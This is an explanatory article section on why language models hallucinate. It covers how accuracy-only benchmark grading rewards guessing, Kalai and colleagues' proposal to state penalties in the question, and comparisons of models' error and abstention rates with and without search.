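
### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess at an unknown birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining. Under this scoring, o4-mini outranks GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors.

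Deducting points for errors changes when a model should answer. If a wrong answer loses L points and the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L), so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure if L is 1, 75% if L is 3 and 90% if L is 9.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks used in popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench, which grades responses to real users' requests, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. They argue that even on WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair response that contains factual errors.

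They then tested whether grading would discourage a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice and gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree. Otherwise it abstains. The table shows the results on SimpleQA when the question doesn't mention how answers are scored. The error rates follow from the published scores, one of which is the share right minus the share wrong.

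| Model | Right → with the check | Wrong → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, without retraining any model or supplying new facts. But it lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

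Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. With these, the method improved every model's score at each of the four penalties they tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of zero, abstaining is pointless, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points, but that gain doesn't measure the benefits of abstaining.

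Stating the penalty also didn't make the models cautious enough. They generally abstained more when the penalty was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The experiment shows which behaviour each scoring rule rewards, but not that right-or-wrong grading caused these models to guess, because nobody trained otherwise identical models under different rules. OpenAI released both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini when most leaderboards ranked models by accuracy, yet o4-mini abstained on 3% of SimpleQA questions and GPT-5-mini on 63%. Grading may encourage developers to build models that guess, but it doesn't force them to.

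### Rates for the leading models of late 2026

Models still differ in their willingness to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) updates the test of expert knowledge described earlier. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In its October results, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. The other figures in the table are approximations derived from the published scores.

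| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of responses not fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high reasoning effort) | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly but also made more than four times as many errors. If hallucination depended mainly on how many facts a model lacks, the model that knew more answers should have hallucinated less. Fable 5.1's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, had a similar profile, ranking first on the benchmark's accuracy measure but 15th at avoiding wrong answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

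GPT-5.5 had an even larger share of errors in an earlier snapshot of the results. On Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, it had the highest accuracy at the time, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it was wrong on 37% of all questions. GPT-6 Astra later had a net score of 44. These scores aren't strictly comparable with the October results, because the updated version dropped questions that had become too easy.

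In the same later snapshot, Jackson and colleagues report the lowest hallucination rate for MiniCPM5-1B, even though it has only about a billion parameters and can store far fewer facts than the leading models. It hallucinated in 1% of the responses that weren't right, so it must have declined or given a partly correct answer in the other 99%. Kalai and colleagues argue that it may even be easier for a small model to identify the questions it can't answer. A model that can't process Māori at all can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

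Answering policy can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower. If only accuracy or only errors were reported, the choice of measure would determine whether the newer model looked better or worse.

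OpenAI's main test for its newer models uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It measures the share of responses with any error and, separately, how often the model repeats the flagged error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with little reasoning. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use.

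### With and without search

Search reduces errors differently, by giving the model facts that it may not know or recall. OpenAI ran the LongFact and FActScore tests described earlier with and without search. The table shows the share of gpt-5-thinking's claims that were wrong, from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Prompts | Without search | With search |
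|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search removed between about a third and three quarters of the errors. Some other models made many more errors that search could remove. OpenAI tested seven models without search, and their error rates on FActScore ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. None of the five models it tested with search had a rate above 5.7%.

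We can't tell from the improvement with retrieval why the errors occurred, because a retrieved page can supply either a fact that the training text lacked or one that the model saw but failed to store or recall.

Search also can't remove every reason to abstain. Kalai and colleagues write in their summary for OpenAI that some models reach nearly 100% on SimpleQA. Those models presumably used search, since none of the four models in the *Nature* experiment exceeded 73%. But Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100% on real questions, because some answers are unavailable anywhere and some questions are too ambiguous to answer.

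### How Kalai and colleagues explain persistent errors

Kalai and colleagues use their bounds to explain why a base model trained on error-free text still makes errors, and the incentives created by grading to explain why errors survive post-training. They don't claim that the bounds predict a chatbot's hallucination rate. They list the claim that hallucinations are inevitable among common misconceptions, since a model can abstain. Their example is a program with a calculator and a database of answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be calibrated.

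On this account, the large difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini is consistent with the theorem, and is to be expected if post-training can change how a model responds to uncertainty.

The first part of the explanation is a theorem that gives a numerical lower bound once the singleton rate and miscalibration are known. The second part is weaker because it predicts that a model graded only on accuracy should answer every question, but doesn't predict how many of those answers will be wrong. That number depends on how often the model is uncertain or mistaken. The incentive to guess is the same whether the training text lacked the fact, the model failed to store it or the model can't recall it.
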